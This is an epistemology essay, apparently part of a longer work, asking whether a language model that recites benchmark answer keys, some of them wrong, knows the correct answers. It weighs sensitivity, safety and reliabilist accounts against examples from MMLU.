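Premise 3 resembles Nozick's condition but varies the key instead of the truth. Suppose a benchmark asks for the capital of Austria and a model recites "Vienna" from the key. If Austria had moved its government to Salzburg a century ago, the key-writer would almost certainly have recorded "Salzburg", and the model would have recited that. Although the model only repeated a string, its answer is sensitive because it depends on the key, which depends on the truth.

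The test for truth-tracking described at the start kept the key's answer fixed while the truth changed. A model that only recites the key fails that test, but Nozick's condition doesn't require the key to stay the same. The recited answer would be insensitive to the truth if the key would have listed "Vienna" whatever the true answer was, for example because its writer had copied it from an old atlas.

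### From wrong keys to right ones

The evidence for premise 3 comes from wrong-key matches, which show what a model did on questions whose keys were wrong. They don't directly show what the model would have done on a correctly keyed question if that question's key had been wrong. That has to be inferred by induction, and the inference is only as strong as the resemblance between the two groups of questions.

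Questions with wrong keys may be harder than average, and a model may rely on recall more often when it can't work out an answer. Wrong-key matches would then exaggerate how much it recites on other questions. Questions with clerical errors in their keys are a fairer sample because such errors can affect any question. Planted wrong answers are better still if researchers choose at random which keys to falsify, because the model's behaviour on those questions is then good evidence of what it would have done on the others.

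Whether the correct keys near an error are lucky also depends on what caused the error. If a program skips a line while copying a four-option answer key, about a quarter of the misplaced letters after the skipped line will happen to be right. A model that recites one of these correct letters is right by luck, because the right answer had no influence on the letter in the key. Correct keys from before the skipped line aren't lucky in this way, because someone worked them out.

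### Mathematical questions

Sensitivity has a bigger problem with the train question. To apply it, one has to ask what the model would answer if the time between 9:40 and 13:05 were not 205 minutes, but it could not be anything else. Philosophers call a claim that could not be false a necessary truth.

On the standard account, a belief is sensitive if the person doesn't hold it in the closest possible situations where it is false. A necessary truth is false in no possible situation, so every belief in one is automatically sensitive, however the person arrived at it. Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity Actually* gives the example of Will, who believes that 4657 is prime because a wildly unreliable guru told him so. The number is prime, so Will's belief is sensitive, but he clearly doesn't know that it is prime.

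A recited 205 also passes the test vacuously, as does every correct answer recited from a purely mathematical benchmark. One could appeal to impossible situations in which arithmetic is different, but Blome-Tillmann notes that accounts that do so are controversial.

Premise 3 avoids the difficulty by varying the key. If the key to the train question had been 265, a model that recites the key would have answered 265. But depending on the key doesn't make an answer lucky. Someone who looks up a logarithm in a printed table depends on the table's entry in the same way, and they don't get the right value by luck.

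Will's belief is lucky because his guru could easily have told him something false, such as that 15 is prime. This diagnosis uses safety, the main rival to sensitivity. Sosa proposed in 1999 that a belief is safe if the person would hold it only if it were true, which roughly means that it is true in all nearby situations in which the person holds it. A necessary truth automatically meets this condition too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Duncan Pritchard therefore also requires that the person's method not lead her to a false belief about something else in any very close situation, or in more than a few of the less close ones.

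This extended condition suits the luck argument much better than sensitivity. If a model recites 205 on one question and 265 on another, the second answer is a false belief that the same method produced, and nobody has to imagine it because it happened. (This assumes that a model's answers count as beliefs. Fierro and colleagues suggest counting a claim as believed if the model is much more confident in it than in the alternatives.)

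### One method or several

The extended condition depends crucially on what counts as the "same method". In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) show how hard this is to specify. They criticize process reliabilism, the theory pioneered by Goldman that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

In Conee and Feldman's example, Smith looks out of the window and sees a maple tree. The process that leads to her belief is at once a visual process, a tree-identifying process and a process of judging a tree by its leaf shape. These types differ in reliability, so the theory gives no verdict until someone specifies which type counts. Conee and Feldman add that the choice must follow a general principle, because otherwise people will pick whichever description supports the verdict they already favour.

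The same difficulty arises for a model that recites every key. Its answers are correct as often as the keys are, which is about 98% of the time if 2% of the keys are wrong and about 67% of the time if a third are. It scores 100% on both benchmarks because the grading program uses the same keys.

MMLU's Virology keys are close to the second case, since a third of them are wrong. The table shows how often a model that recited MMLU's keys would be right. It counts only questions with exactly one correct option, which lowers the Virology figure from 67% to 57%.

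| Description of the process | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reciting MMLU's keys | 98.5% |
| Reciting its Professional Law keys | 98% |
| Reciting its College Chemistry keys | 78% |
| Reciting its Virology keys | 57% |
| Reciting the keys that are correct | 100% |

When the model gets a Virology question right, the process behind its answer is 98.5%, 57% or 100% reliable, depending on how that process is described. The description in the last row explains nothing, because it sorts the keys by whether they are correct. But MMLU and Virology are both natural categories, so someone defending the luck argument could choose Virology while an opponent chose MMLU.

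Conee and Feldman consider letting science settle the matter, but object that a single process belongs to many scientific kinds. For language models, the science would be the study of their internal workings, which may be able to separate recall from calculation. Yan and colleagues tried to do this by tracing memorized answers to particular layers. Such study is less likely to distinguish recalling a Virology key from recalling a law key, since the model may use the same mechanism for both.

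Premise 2 also fails for a model that recites only some keys. In an earlier example, a model that matched 30% of the wrong keys had recalled about 26% of them, and its accuracy without recall was 90%. Suppose that it recalls correct keys at the same rate and that 2% of the benchmark's keys are wrong. The share of questions it answers correctly is then

0.26 × 0.98 + 0.74 × 0.90 ≈ 0.92.

Recall produced only about 0.25 of that 0.92, or 28% of the correct answers. The luck argument doesn't apply to the other 72%.

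A model that would have reproduced a wrong answer from the key may still have worked out the correct answer instead of reciting it. The small addition model that Du and colleagues trained did not need to memorize the sums with correct answers, because adding gave the recorded result. If they had corrupted one of those sums too, the model would very probably have memorized the false answer, as it did with the other corrupted sums. It would then have used a different method from the one that produced the right answer. Nozick's grandmother can see that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, she would similarly have been wrong only because she would have relied on her family instead of her eyes.

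### Learning from a book with misprints

Even if a model does recite every key, its correct answers may not be lucky. A student who reads in a mostly accurate textbook that Vienna is the capital of Austria knows that it is, even if she has believed a misprint on another page. Books contain misprints, and if believing one made everything else a reader learned from the book lucky, hardly anyone would know anything from reading. A model that recites a mostly accurate key seems to be in a similar position to the student, and its wrong-key matches are like the misprint she believed.

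Sosa's best-known objection to sensitivity supports this reply. As Zhao recounts it, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building and believes a few moments later that it is in the basement. The chute is well maintained and has never failed. If the bag had snagged, Ernie would still have believed that it had arrived. His belief therefore appears insensitive, yet he seems to know where the bag is.

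If a carefully checked key contained a clerical error, a model that recites the key would give a wrong answer, much as a snagged bag would mislead Ernie. A method can fail in unusual circumstances like these and still provide knowledge in ordinary ones, so Premise 4 is too strong. It would have to say that the method could *easily* have produced a false answer.

Some defenders of sensitivity reply that if the bag were not in the basement, the most likely reason would be that Ernie never dropped it, perhaps because the chute was closed. He would then not have used his method, so his belief would count as sensitive. Zhao shows that this reading also counts some lucky beliefs as sensitive. Suppose the grandmother's eyesight is so poor that she can't tell a sick person from a healthy one. If her grandson were ill, she would hear about him from her family and not use her eyes, so her belief that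 he is well would count as sensitive even though it is clearly lucky.

We can similarly describe the model's method as either reciting whatever the key contains or reciting this particular string. The first method would have produced "Salzburg" if Salzburg were Austria's capital, but the second would have produced "Vienna" whatever the capital was.

The testimony reply needs more than a high success rate. Someone who holds one of 50 lottery tickets and believes, before hearing the result, that it has lost will be right 98% of the time, as often as a model that recites a key with 2% errors. Yet many philosophers deny that he knows it has lost. One difference is that the odds would have been the same if his ticket had won, whereas a careful key-writer would have recorded a different answer if the truth had been different. The reply therefore works better for keys that people worked out or checked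 than for keys that merely turn out to be mostly right.

It is much weaker for a key in which a third of the answers are wrong. A student with such a textbook would be like Henry among the facades. But sensitivity doesn't reliably capture what is wrong here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections by Saul Kripke that use Henry's case to show this. If the real barn stands on ground where nobody could have put up a facade, Henry's belief is sensitive, because without the barn he would have seen nothing there. And if the facades are always green and the real barns always red, his belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive, while his belief that he sees a barn is not. He seems equally lucky in each case.

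A benchmark could have the same feature. Suppose faulty software produced most of the Virology keys, but someone typed a few by hand and checked them. A model that recites one of the hand-typed keys has a sensitive answer. But if the model treats all the keys alike, the surrounding errors make its success look as lucky as Henry's. For anyone who shares that intuition, luck depends on the other keys the model would have followed, while sensitivity concerns only one answer at a time.

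Safety takes those other keys into account, but philosophers disagree about how many errors it allows. Timothy Williamson's version allows none in sufficiently similar cases. If every recited answer is a similar case, a single wrong-key match means that the model knows none of the answers it recited, and that the student whose book has one misprint knows nothing she learned from it. That conclusion is hard to accept, so a defender of this version would have to count fewer cases as similar. Pritchard's version allows a few errors in less similar cases. Under it, a model could still know the correct answers it recites from a key with 2% errors, but not those it recites from the Virology keys.

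Safety may also be too strict about beliefs that could easily have been false. In a case by Juan Comesaña, Judy gives guests correct directions to a party, but would have sent anyone who looked like Michael elsewhere. One guest almost came in a realistic Michael costume. That guest could easily have ended up with a false belief about the party's location, yet Comesaña thinks he knows where it is. Suppose a proofreader corrected a benchmark answer from 265 to 205 the day before the benchmark's release. A model that memorized 205 could easily have memorized 265, but if Comesaña is right, that alone doesn't make its answer lucky.

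Process reliability is a less strict standard. Conee and Feldman adopt William Alston's formulation, in which a process is reliable if it yields a high proportion of truths in the situations we typically encounter. A rate of 98% is probably high enough and 67% is probably too low, but there is no agreed threshold between them.

### Where the two sides disagree

People who call the model's correct answers lucky and defenders of the testimony reply can agree about every answer the model gives. They disagree partly about methods, and audits can't settle that part. Both sides have the same error rates in the table, but they still have to decide whether to group a Virology answer with the other Virology answers or with all of MMLU.

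They may also disagree about how reliable the model's source is, and the evidence could help resolve this. A model could often have learned an answer from texts other than the key. Thousands of web pages give the capital of Austria, so changing one benchmark's key to "Salzburg" would probably not change the model's answer, and premise 3 would be false. For an obscure fact about a virus, the key or its source textbook may be almost the only relevant text the model saw, in which case its answer is only as reliable as that text. A random audit can estimate a key's error rate, but researchers would need to search the training data to learn whether the model had other sources.

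The remaining disagreement is about whether the model can tell good sources from bad ones. Becker and Black describe the basic idea behind sensitivity as a capacity to tell situations where a claim is true from those where it isn't. Henry lacks that capacity when he looks at barns from the road. A student has some of it, because she would probably notice if her textbook recommended sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. A model that recites this answer from MMLU has failed to reject an answer key entry that its other knowledge should have made suspicious. Reciting an error about an obscure protein would be weaker evidence that the model lacks the capacity, since a careful student might believe it too.

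A model that discriminates can be more reliable than the key it learned from. Suppose a third of the keys are wrong, and the model recites 90% of the correct keys but only 30% of the wrong ones. The share of its recited answers that are correct is

(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.86,

compared with 0.67 if it recited all the keys equally often. Something like this may have happened in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, where larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

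Fierro and colleagues suggest testing for discrimination directly. To show that a model knows a claim in the sense based on Zagzebski's work, researchers would trace the claim to the training data and then show that the model knows those data are reliable. They could test the second part with a linear probe for whether the model's activations distinguish reliable from unreliable training data. As with other probes, success wouldn't show that this distinction affects which answers the model recites.

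The requirement may also be too demanding. A child who learns from her first geography book that Vienna is the capital of Austria can't assess the book's reliability, but most people would still say she knows it. If the book's reliability is enough for her to know it, then a model that recites a reliable answer key also knows the answers, but if she needs at least some ability to notice a bad book, we need evidence that the model can notice a bad key.

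Researchers could get such evidence by training a model on two invented sets of questions, each with its own recognizable style. They would falsify a random 2% of the keys in one set and a random third in the other. The questions would have to be about facts the model could partly check against its other training data. After training, the researchers would compare what share of each set's false keys the model recited. If the shares were equal, the model would have shown no sign of relying less on the worse source, and even someone who accepts the testimony reply would have reason to call its correct answers from that source lucky.
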